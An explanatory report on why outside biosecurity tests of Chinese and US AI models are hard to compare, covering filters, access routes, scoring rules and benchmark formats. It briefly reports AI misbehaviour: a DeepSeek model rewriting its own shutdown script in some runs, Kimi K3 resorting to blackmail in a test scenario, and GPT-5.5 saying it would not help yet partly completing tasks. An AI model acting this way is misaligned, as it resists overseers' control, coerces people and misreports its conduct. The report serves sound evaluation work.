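# Why outside biological tests of Chinese and US frontier AI models are hard to compare

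## What outside testers measure and what a system card reports

Companies that build large AI models test them for knowledge and skills that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. US developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish the results in a system card, the report released with a new model. The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), publish much less. Much of what the public knows about their models' biology therefore comes from government institutes, nonprofits and individual auditors, and readers compare those outside figures with the ones in US system cards.

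Comparing two models' scores can mislead even when the same tester produced both. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, gave the same 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi K3 got 88.9% right, while Claude got 26.4%, about what random guessing among four options would score. Claude's score was low mainly because a filter blocked 757 of its questions and the scoring counted each as a wrong answer.

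### Ability and refusal

Agarwal's questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of knowledge related to hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is a capability test, meaning that it measures what a model knows or can do. From a safety standpoint a high score is unwelcome, since the model then has more of the knowledge that a would-be attacker lacks. (A virologist with a failed experiment would see the same score as good news.)

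A safeguard test measures how often a model or service declines hazardous requests, so a higher refusal rate is better. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes one such test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks, and should answer the other 144, which are harmless but often borderline. Across 52 models, refusal rates on the hazardous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Among open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, the highest rate was below 50%. Almost every model answered almost all the harmless prompts, so the models that refused the most hazardous prompts were not simply refusing biology questions in general.

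Safeguard tests usually don't measure whether an answer is right. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, used a private set of sensitive biology questions in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and scored only whether a model complied and how much detail it gave. A model that answered every question confidently and wrongly would do badly. Capability tests have the opposite problem, because a model that could answer correctly but declines is scored as if it couldn't. This happened to Claude when the filter turned a test of knowledge into something closer to a test of safeguards, but the result was still labeled a knowledge score.

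### How people reach a model

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and this model-level safeguard is part of the weights. Whoever hosts the model can also add a system-level safeguard, a separate filter that reads requests or replies and blocks some of them. Which safeguards a tester encounters depends on how they access the model.

| Route | Refusals trained into the weights | Filters around the model |
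|---|---|---|
| The developer's app | Present | The developer's own |
| The developer's programming interface (API) | Present | The developer's own, which may differ from the app's |
| Another company's API | Present | Whatever that company adds, possibly nothing; if it only forwards requests to the developer, the developer's filters still apply |
| Downloaded weights | Present until someone removes them | None, unless the user adds one |

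Kimi K3's responses can vary greatly depending on which company hosts it. When Agarwal tested it on Moonshot's own servers, through a service that forwards requests, a filter returned empty replies to 93.1% of the WMDP questions. Together AI, a US hosting company, ran the same official weights without such a filter. The model still declined 86.5% of unsafe prompts there, along with 4% of harmless ones, in a general refusal test that did not focus on biology.

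A filter runs on the developer's servers as a separate program, so the developer can turn it off for one customer and leave it on for everyone else. OpenAI did this for SecureBio, which tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026 with the biology filter off. CAISI had similar access to three US models for its capability tests. In both cases, the models could still refuse requests because of training built into their weights. The GPT-5.5 version that SecureBio scored refused nothing on a virology question set, but on most of a series of protein-design tasks it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest.

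Testers don't need a developer's invitation to test a Chinese open-weight model without filters. They can download the weights and run them on rented hardware, and any other group can repeat the work a year later. People who want to misuse the model can also run it this way. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that after release a developer permanently loses the ability to improve safeguards, control who has access or withdraw the model. An unfiltered score for a US model therefore describes a system that only a few invited testers can use, while an unfiltered score for a Chinese open-weight model describes one the public already has.

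### The forms a biology test takes

The cheapest tests to run have fixed answers. In WMDP, the model picks one option and a program checks it against a key. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, compared many of its questions to a science quiz and found that leading models already scored close to the maximum. They put more trust in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions from SecureBio about practical laboratory work, often with images, in which the model must select all the correct answers. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio reported that the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

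Other tests require a written answer. SecureBio's World Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have, and a grader marks each answer against a rubric of things it must and must not contain. Written answers are harder to get right by luck, but they give the grader more influence over the score.

In an agentic test, the model works on a computer over many steps, running code and using specialist software. One of SecureBio's tasks is to write the program for a liquid-handling laboratory robot. These tests are hard to score because GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote that it would not help and then completed part of the task anyway. Some runs that SecureBio classed as refusals still earned points.

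Experts can also test a model by talking to it. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours talking to GPT-5.5. They found weaknesses that a test scored against an answer key would have missed. For example, the model could refuse less firmly when a request was framed to sound harmless. But these conversations don't produce a score, and the scientists had trouble comparing GPT-5.5 even with its predecessor, GPT-5.4, because the two models had different guardrails.

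Trials with human participants come closest to testing the real concern. The organisers give some people a model and others only ordinary sources such as internet search, then compare how well each group does. Anthropic ran such a trial for Claude Opus 4, on planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Ho and Berg could not make sense of the trial's danger threshold from the published description. The threshold was five times an internet-only baseline of 25%, which is 125% and possible only if the scale runs past 100. They also noted that existing trials were often text-based and so did not test the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

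US system cards combine these forms in different proportions. In June 2025, Ho and Berg counted automatically graded question sets as about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Many of the remaining tests were private and described in so little detail that readers had to take the results on trust. Outsiders cannot rerun private tests on Chinese models such as Qwen or Kimi. Ho and Berg found that people rarely know how one company's model would do on another company's test, except on public question sets where models already score near the maximum.

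Developers test mainly to decide what safeguards their own new models need, and a ranking of everybody's models would not settle that. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recorded that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Such a result is enough for a cautious release decision, but it shows very little about whether the model is more capable than DeepSeek's.

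### Who does the outside testing

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, compares Chinese and US models. It downloads the Chinese models' weights and runs them on its own servers. UK AISI does comparable work for the British government, though its joint test of Kimi K3 with CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered hacking but not biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit, writes many of the biology tests and keeps a public dashboard of scores for models from nine companies, all tested through the same pipeline. SaferAI, another nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

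Some outside testers are small independent auditors like Agarwal, who works under the name Anzen Research, publishes the test logs and relies on ordinary customer accounts, which a provider can cut off. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key for "prohibitive biological use" after the WMDP questions were sent through it.

### What Chinese developers publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. It found public safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had a result by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count covers all kinds of safety results, so at most 31 of the models had a biology result that SemiAnalysis could find. The companies may well have tested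 more in private. DIGITIMES, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, with no details of its scope or timing.

An expert panel graded three of the four developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek each got an F for risk assessment, as did the French company Mistral. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework. The index credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about misaligned behaviour in its models, which is a separate subject from biology. CAISI noted that Z.ai reported no safeguard results when it released GLM-5.2 later in June.

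DeepSeek has since changed course. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks, including chemical and biological ones. According to 赵's *Beijing News* report, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), the company must now answer three questions before a release: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards for that form of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If DeepSeek plans to release the weights, it repeats the tests with the service's filters off, because downloaders would not have those filters. It also approves hosted service and open weights separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

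DeepSeek's risk management policy relies on comparisons between Chinese and US models. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the company sorts each model into one of three tiers, depending on whether it falls short of the strongest open-weight model, matches it, or matches the closed frontier models. DeepSeek must document a safety margin before it releases the weights of a top-tier model. If the company tests US models through their public APIs, filters could lower their biology scores and make its own model look closer to the frontier than it is. That error would favor caution, because it could place a model in a higher tier than it belongs in.

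These steps are all procedural, and no biology results have come from them yet. The technology reporter 程 (2026) wrote in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek has promised a model card with every general-purpose release. DeepSeek also commissioned an outside assessment of its V4-Pro-0813 model from the safety organisation Concordia AI, which published it on 25 November. One of Concordia's findings concerns loss of control but is also relevant to access. ChinaTechNews reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them.

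### What a fair comparison needs

A difference between two scores reflects a difference between the models only if the tests were otherwise the same. The questions must match, down to the subset, because SecureBio reports VCT results for both the full test and a text-only part. The grader must be the same and must treat refusals the same way, because some testers count a refusal as zero, while others exclude refusals and publish a refusal-corrected score. Access must also match, including the route to the model and any filters along it. CAISI did not use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own APIs, and it warned that tests run through them might give different results.

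The version matters because developers test early builds and hosts sometimes run compressed copies. A hosted service can also change while its name stays the same. SecureBio found that refusals of BioTIER's hazardous prompts by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% over three months because Google had added a filter to the API. Settings include whether the model reasons before it answers, and for how long. Effort, which testers call elicitation, covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and further training used to draw out a model's best performance.

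Testers can easily change two of these conditions at once. Agarwal ran Kimi K3 with reasoning on and Moonshot's filter active, then ran it on Together AI with reasoning off and no filter. Its score on an honesty test fell from 0.94 to 0.508. The two runs don't show how much of the drop came from removing the filter and how much from turning off reasoning. A third run, on Together AI with reasoning on, would mostly separate the two effects.

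## Three views on whether the results can be compared

Testers can rarely match all of these conditions, and they disagree about what to do when they can't. Some want one evaluator to test every model with the same procedure. Others consider any single score too unstable to use and would report a range. A third view is that comparing ability under matched conditions is the wrong goal, because the danger depends on which models a would-be attacker can get and what safeguards those models have. These views don't belong to separate groups of people, and SecureBio's staff have contributed to work on all three approaches.

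### One evaluator, one procedure

If every model takes the same test under the same conditions, differences in testing can't explain a gap in scores. SecureBio's public dashboard, announced on 17 June 2026, is based on this idea. SecureBio says it uses a standardized pipeline and identical configurations "to ensure fair and valid comparisons". The dashboard holds more than three years of results on over a dozen measures, from VCT to agentic tasks, and includes an aggregate score called the Bio Capabilities Index. An early version, which SecureBio's Bryce Cai showed in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, also included tests written by other groups.

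SecureBio uses BioTIER to report refusals alongside ability. The Chinese models in its refusal results are DeepSeek-V3.1 and V4 Pro, three Qwen models (Qwen3-235B Thinking, Qwen3.5 397B and Qwen3.7 Max), Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and GLM-5.2. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, after these tests. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave each of these models, and models from six other developers, the same prompts ten times. The same panel of three AI models judged the replies to prompts that a service did not block outright.

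CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best evidence that a common procedure matters. DeepSeek's own figures showed the model matching US models that were about two months old, while CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its tests, some of them private, before seeing any results. It also controlled the computing budgets and the software that let models work as agents, and it checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

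The gap came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, so it reflects the choice of questions more than the settings. CAISI covered hacking, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so the gap also didn't come from a dedicated biology test.

Testers also have to decide what counts as the same procedure. SecureBio says it uses identical configurations, whereas CAISI runs Chinese models with the settings each developer recommends, which can differ between models. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Giving every model a plainer prompt would also have applied the same procedure to all of them, but it would probably have understated what GLM-5.2 can do. There is no settled rule for such choices. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*,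 a call for comments that closed in March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

Results may not be comparable even when the same evaluator uses the same questions. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of BioTIER's hazardous prompts than GPT-5.4 did, but OpenAI had turned off the biology filter for the GPT-5.5 test and not for the earlier one. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well the public version of GPT-5.5 would refuse such prompts. SecureBio's policy, set out in *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, is to ask developers for a version close to the one they will release and another without safety filters or safety training, and to disclose which versions it received.

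### A range instead of a score

Agarwal goes further in an audit of Kimi K3, arguing that "single-point summaries are not stable enough for policy use". In a scenario where Kimi K3 could resort to blackmail, it did so in 4% of runs on Moonshot's filtered service with reasoning on. On Together AI, with no such filter and reasoning off, it did so in 22% or 26% of runs, depending on how Agarwal classified the replies. Reporting either result alone would be misleading.

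This range is different from the margin of error usually reported with a score. SecureBio ran the VCT on GPT-5.5 at least ten times and reported a margin of plus or minus 0.3 points. That margin measures how much the score varies when SecureBio repeats the test with the same settings. It doesn't include the effect of less reasoning or an active filter, which can change the score far more.

Agarwal also wants testers to say whether each figure estimates a lower or an upper bound. Moonshot's filter can hide bad behavior, so the 4% is a lower bound on how often Kimi K3 misbehaves. The Together AI figure isn't an upper bound, because turning reasoning off may have changed the model's behavior too, and other prompts might have produced more blackmail. In a biology knowledge test, a filtered result is usually a lower bound on what the model knows.

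A model's score can change even when the test stays the same. Marshall and colleagues retested four US models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first runs, with the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often because of a new filter, but GPT-5.5 refused 15 percentage points fewer of the hazardous prompts and Grok 4.20 refused 12 points fewer. Claude Opus 4.8's refusal rate barely changed. A saved copy of a Chinese model's weights doesn't change in this way, so the US figure in a US-China comparison is likely to go out of date first.

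The case for ranges is weaker for biology knowledge than for behavior. Agarwal tried two configurations for Kimi K3's biology score, but only one was usable because Moonshot's filter blocked nearly all of the questions in the other. A range also depends on which configurations the tester tries. One badly chosen setting can make almost any model look unpredictable, and two ranges can be compared fairly only if the testers varied the same things.

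A more modest view is that developers should disclose enough for others to judge their results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts. Two of the paper's eight authors worked at SecureBio. Under the standard, developers would report details such as the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, the developer could show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

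STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test. Developers' reporting also needed improvement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, and found that each gave useful details missing from the others.

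Disclosure can also show that two results are not comparable without providing a way to fix the problem. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, and Concordia AI have brought together evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States to work on this. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), good reporting can show whether evaluators tested different systems or used different procedures, but it can't establish that two methods measure the same thing. The group plans to work out which conditions evaluators must hold constant and which they need only report.

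### What a misuser can reach

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues from the attacker's position that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", The Next Web reported alongside SaferAI's results for GLM-5.2. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks but lacked their tendency to refuse. An attacker can't use abilities that a filter blocks, and downloaded weights come without a filter. A somewhat weaker model could therefore be more dangerous, and Papadatos concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

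SecureBio makes a similar argument about the whole market. Its article on BioTIER put closed models' lead over open ones at around four months and argued that even the strongest safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are freely available. One developer's strictness does little to stop an attacker who can choose another model. Marshall and colleagues found that the least cautious model in their study answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts by itself, and that combining the answers of six models raised the total only to 388.

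However, the graders in that study checked whether an answer contained what the user had asked for, not whether it was correct. A permissive model that gets the biology wrong may be of little use to an attacker. Papadatos's argument therefore also needs a capability score, and it is persuasive for GLM-5.2 because SaferAI found the model both capable and permissive.

OpenAI has also released open-weight models, and its gpt-oss 120B refused only 47.1% of the hazardous prompts in Marshall and colleagues' study, so the divide isn't simply between Chinese and US models. *RefusalBench*, a separate test of 19 models in May 2026, found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical biology prompts. The developer's country did not predict the rate, though the sample was small and included only one European model. The company providing the model did predict it, and the study attributed the effect of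 Anthropic's service more to how users reached the model than to its weights.

One safeguard score per model is not enough if safeguards depend heavily on how people access the model. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate report for each major way a company offers a model, because safeguards can differ between customers and platforms. For an open-weight model, one of those reports would have to cover downloaded copies.

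Even a test of what the public can access does not measure biological risk directly. NTI points out that no capability test, safeguard test or human trial does. To estimate risk from a score, an evaluator has to specify who the attacker is, what they already have and which step is holding them back. If the attacker lacks materials or laboratory skill, a model that provides more facts may change the risk very little.

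How people use the model also matters. On leaving the leadership of SecureBio's AI group, Seth Donoughe warned in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that measuring the model alone can mislead, because scientists and AI systems increasingly produce results together. Testers have no agreed method for measuring that combination either. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift, the improvement in what people can do with access to AI.

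### The same two scores, read three ways

Suppose a tester gives 200 biology questions to two invented models, Alder and Birch. Alder is a US model available only through its developer's API. Birch is a Chinese open-weight model, which the tester downloads. Alder scores 48% and Birch scores 60%.

The developer's filter blocked 60 of Alder's questions, and the tester marked them all wrong. Alder answered the other 140 and got 96 right. Birch answered every question and got 120 right. The way the tester scores blocked questions heavily affects Alder's score but not Birch's.

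| Treatment of the 60 blocked questions | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 96 of 200 = 48% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| Leave them out | 96 of 140 = 69% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| Turn the filter off and ask again (invented result) | 130 of 200 = 65% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| Assume Alder would get them all right | 156 of 200 = 78% | 120 of 200 = 60% |

An evaluator who wants one procedure for both models would not accept 48% and 60% as a comparison of ability. They would ask Alder's developer to turn off the filter, and would then rerun the test. If Alder then gets 130 questions right, it leads by five percentage points. Leaving out the blocked questions would work less well. The filter probably didn't block a random selection, so Alder's 69% on the remaining questions may come from an easier set than the one Birch was given.

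If the developer refuses to turn off the filter, Agarwal's approach would be to report that Alder's score without the filter, at the same settings, lies between 48% and 78%. Suppose Birch's score also drops to 52% when the tester switches off its reasoning. Birch's range of 52% to 60% then falls entirely inside Alder's, so the tester can't say which model knows more.

By Papadatos's argument, the original scores are more useful. A member of the public can get 96 correct answers from Alder and 120 from Birch, whereas the 65% applies to a version of Alder that almost nobody can use. The original scores could still understate the danger from both models, because someone might find a way around Alder's filter or train Birch further on biology.

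So the same test can support the conclusions that Alder is more capable, that the ranking is unknown and that Birch is the greater worry, and these could all be true at once. NTI's working group plans a similar exercise to see whether participants disagree about the evidence, the likely attacker or how much risk is acceptable. Participants will take one finding and decide what they would do about safeguards or release.

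### Where the views part

Evaluators who favor a common procedure can guarantee identical questions only for the results they produce themselves. A reader who compares a SecureBio score with one from a system card is still comparing two procedures, even if both tests have the same name. Reporting ranges doesn't solve this, because a range on easy questions can't be compared with a range on hard ones.

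People disagree about how to score blocked answers because they want to measure different things. Those who want to know what a model knows treat a blocked question as missing data and think it is a mistake to count it as wrong. Zero is the right score for those who want to measure what an attacker can obtain, since the user received nothing.

There is a related dispute about which product to test. CAISI avoids choosing by running two comparisons. Its GLM-5.2 assessment measured the US models' abilities with their system-level safeguards off, then measured their refusals with the safeguards on, as the public would encounter them. Combining a number from each comparison can mislead readers because the US models were configured differently in the two.

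Choosing which version of a model to test raises a similar problem. An early build may be the only version a developer will share without filters, but the public never uses it. A compressed copy of a Chinese model may perform worse than the original but be the version people run. Testers who want the fairest comparison between two models could reasonably choose different versions from testers who want to assess the models in circulation.

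Testing both models with equal effort is also a different standard from trying to get the best performance out of each. Giving them the same prompts and computing budget treats them equally but may suit one better. NTI adds that a low score helps rule out an ability only if the test could have detected it and the tester made an adequate attempt to draw it out. An evaluator concerned with misuse would match the level of effort to what a plausible attacker could manage, which may be much less than what a government laboratory puts in.

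Finally, evaluators differ over how far statistics can correct for mismatched tests. CAISI estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together, which lets it place models on one scale even when some results are missing. This method requires some overlap in the questions given to different models and a record of each answer. Agarwal fitted a similar statistical model to three comparison systems but had to leave out Kimi K3 because the public files did not include its answers to individual questions.

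## Different questions, formats and graders behind the same benchmark names

A statistical correction only works if both models answered some of the same questions, and a shared benchmark name doesn't guarantee that they did. Developers leave out questions with images, change the answer format, use an early draft of a test, or write a new test and keep part of the old name. Developers have done all of these things with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

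Ho and Berg surveyed eight developers in June 2025 and found that the three public tests appearing most often in the developers' reports were VCT, WMDP and parts of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research tasks from the research organisation FutureHouse. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no biological evaluations published by DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI or Mistral, so VCT scores for Chinese models tend to come from other groups, who each choose which questions and format to use.

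### How VCT works

A typical VCT question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. SecureBio also left out a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

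Testers can run VCT in several formats. SecureBio recommends the all-correct format, in which someone who finds three of four correct statements, or adds a wrong one, gets nothing. The US developer Reflection AI used the same rule when it compared its first open-weight model, Beam, with twelve others. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives it as a formula:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

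Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The term after the sum sign equals 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise.

This strict rule helps explain the expert virologists' low average of 22.1%. Another reason, according to SecureBio, is that each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual specialists matched that consensus less often than SecureBio had expected. A model trained on the writing of a whole field may be better at finding the consensus than any one specialist, so a score above 22.1% doesn't show that the model is better at lab work. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. If the models are right about some of those, the strongest models lose points for correct answers.

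### What guessing is worth

A blind guess succeeds 25% of the time on a question with four options and one correct answer. If the correct answer can be any combination of one or more of four statements, there are 15 possible answers, and a blind guess succeeds about 7% of the time. Questions on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), which SecureBio modelled on VCT, have between four and ten statements, and a question with ten has 1,023 possible answers.

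Partial knowledge also helps less when a question can have several correct answers. A model that can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance on a single-choice question. If it instead has to judge four statements and is sure about only two, four combinations may remain, which gives it a 25% chance. The table below shows how a model would score if it judged each statement independently and with the same accuracy. Real models' errors are probably less independent.

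| Statements in the question | Blind guess | Each statement judged with 90% accuracy | Each statement judged with 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7% | 66% | 81% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 60% |

A model that gets five points better at judging single statements scores about 20 points higher on six-statement questions. The all-correct rule therefore produces larger score gaps between good models and slightly better ones than single choice does, and much lower scores for the same knowledge.

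In its o3 system card, OpenAI used a single-choice version of VCT and reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1. SecureBio later gave both models the all-correct version, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out.

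Correcting for lucky guesses would not have accounted for the difference. If the single-choice questions had four options, the usual correction turns 59% into (59 − 25) / 75, or about 45%. That is close to o3's later score but ten points too high for o1. So no fixed formula converts scores between the two formats, even for models from the same company.

OpenAI's o3 report and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report both used an early variant of VCT with a slightly different question set. Google also used single choice, while Anthropic's Claude 4 report used the all-correct format. Within about ten weeks in 2025, three leading US developers published "VCT" results in two formats and from two question sets.

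Meta found a similar drop on its private biology test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a small open-weight coding model and three comparison models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Qwen3-Coder scored 71.1% on the 200 single-answer questions and 35.2% on the 100 questions with several correct answers. The other three models scored 31 to 41 points lower on the second set. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the drop may come from harder material.

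### Questions with and without images

Because 221 of VCT's 322 questions have an image, those questions carry 69% of the weight in a full score:

Full score = 0.31 × text-only score + 0.69 × image score

Suppose two models both get 55% of the text-only questions right, but one gets 55% of the image questions and the other gets 35%. Their scores on the full test are 55% and 41%, although a text-only test would show a tie. A model that doesn't accept images can take only the 101 text-only questions, so a comparison that includes it has to use that subset for every model.

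Meta used the text-only subset, on which Qwen3-Coder scored 25.7% and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% under the all-correct rule. Meta compared both with an expert score of 22%, which isn't a clean comparison because SecureBio drew the experts' questions from the full test, which includes images. The 22% doesn't show whether experts would do better or worse on the text-only questions.

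Reflection AI used a second edition, VCT-V2, which has 279 questions, 107 of them text-only. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 each scored 50.5%, and the expert reference was 21.1%. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on the original 322 questions and measured 52.0%, so GLM-5.2's higher score doesn't show that a Chinese open-weight model has overtaken OpenAI's at virology. VCT-V2 has fewer questions than the original but more text-only ones, so at least six of the text-only questions must be new or rewritten.

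MBCT allows a better comparison between Chinese and US models. It has 200 questions and no images, and it uses the all-correct rule. Reflection AI measured 59.3% for Kimi K3 and 59.0% for Qwen 3.8 Max. SecureBio measured 56.2% for the pre-release GPT-5.5, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 60% for the successor model. If both testers used the same release of MBCT, the best Chinese open-weight models are roughly level with OpenAI's on routine molecular biology. The testers didn't coordinate their settings, so a gap of two or three points means little. MBCT covers common laboratory methods, so a tie on it doesn't imply a tie in virology.

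### The 61% score for Grok 4.1

A public leaderboard, LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*, ranks xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking first, at 61.0%. Yet in April 2026 SecureBio described GPT-5.5's 52.0% as higher than any other leading model it had tested. Grok 4.1 came out in November 2025, so the leaderboard seems to show that an older model scored nine points higher than GPT-5.5.

LLM Stats ranks Grok 4.1 first on this test, but it tracks no other model there and marks the score as self-reported. The score matches the one in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), where xAI explains that it removed the model's safeguards and used only questions without images. SecureBio's 52.0% is for the full test, which includes images.

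xAI does not specify whether Grok had to select every correct statement on VCT or only a single answer. It calls VCT a multiple-choice benchmark, but people use that term for both formats. If xAI used single choice, Grok's 61% would be unremarkable, close to the 59% that OpenAI had reported for o1 and o3.

The two results could be compatible even if xAI did apply the all-correct rule. A model with 61% on the text-only questions would score 52% on the full test if it got about 48% of the image questions right:

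0.31 × 61 + 0.69 × 48 ≈ 52

Grok 4.1 probably did worse than that on images, which would put its full score below GPT-5.5's. xAI reported only 34% for Grok 4.1 on FigQA, the part of LAB-Bench about interpreting scientific figures, where the human baseline is 77%. FigQA doesn't test virology, so this is weak evidence that Grok 4.1 isn't the better model on the full VCT. A fair comparison would use GPT-5.5's text-only result, which SecureBio also charts, and xAI would need to confirm the format.

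xAI's later cards add to the confusion. In November 2025 the company listed the earlier Grok 4 at 60% on VCT. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4 has 55% and the new model 54%, with no explanation for the change and no mention of text-only questions. Moving to the full test would produce a drop from 60% to 55% if Grok 4 got about 53% of the image questions right. That seems high for a model with 29% on FigQA, so a different format or prompt is at least as likely.

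The company, now writing as SpaceXAI, reports scores on VCT of 65.5% for Grok 4.5 and 67.4% for Grok 4.6 in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The card describes VCT as multimodal but doesn't give the subset or the answer format. It also lists a score of 47.8% for Grok 4.6 on "Biosecurity VCT", an internal companion test with different questions, some of which the model should refuse to answer. A search for Grok's VCT score could therefore turn up 48%, 54%, 61% or 67%, depending on the model and the test.

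| Model and reported score | Source | Questions | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 59% | OpenAI's system card | Early variant | One correct answer |
| o3, 44% | SecureBio | All 322 | All correct statements |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release), 52.0% | SecureBio | All 322 | All correct statements |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking, 61% | xAI | Text-only | "Multiple-choice" |
| Grok 4.6, 67.4% | SpaceXAI | Not specified | Not specified |
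| Qwen3-Coder, 25.7% | Meta | 101 text-only | All correct statements |
| GLM-5.2, 56.4% | Reflection AI | VCT-V2 | All correct statements |

Only the second and third rows support a direct comparison, and both models in them are from OpenAI.

### Tests that no longer separate models

A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, but not VCT. Developers still report WMDP and LAB-Bench scores, partly because the questions are public and cheap to run. Two models with nearly equal scores on these tests can look equally capable even if one is better.

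In Meta's results, two models that nearly tied on one biology benchmark were well apart on two others. Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's own model, scored 86.4% on WMDP's biology questions, and gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3%. On the text-only part of VCT, Maverick scored 27.3% and gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%. On BioLP-Bench, in which a model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail, they scored 15.9% and 25.0%, respectively.

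WMDP scores also differ little between older and newer models. Agarwal's 88.9% for Kimi K3, a 2026 model, is only 2.5 points above Meta's figure for Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025. SpaceXAI reported a slightly lower score for Grok 4.6 (90.0%) than for Grok 4.5 (90.9%), although Grok 4.6 did better on VCT. Similar WMDP scores are therefore weak evidence that Chinese and US models are equally dangerous, since models released a year apart also score nearly the same.

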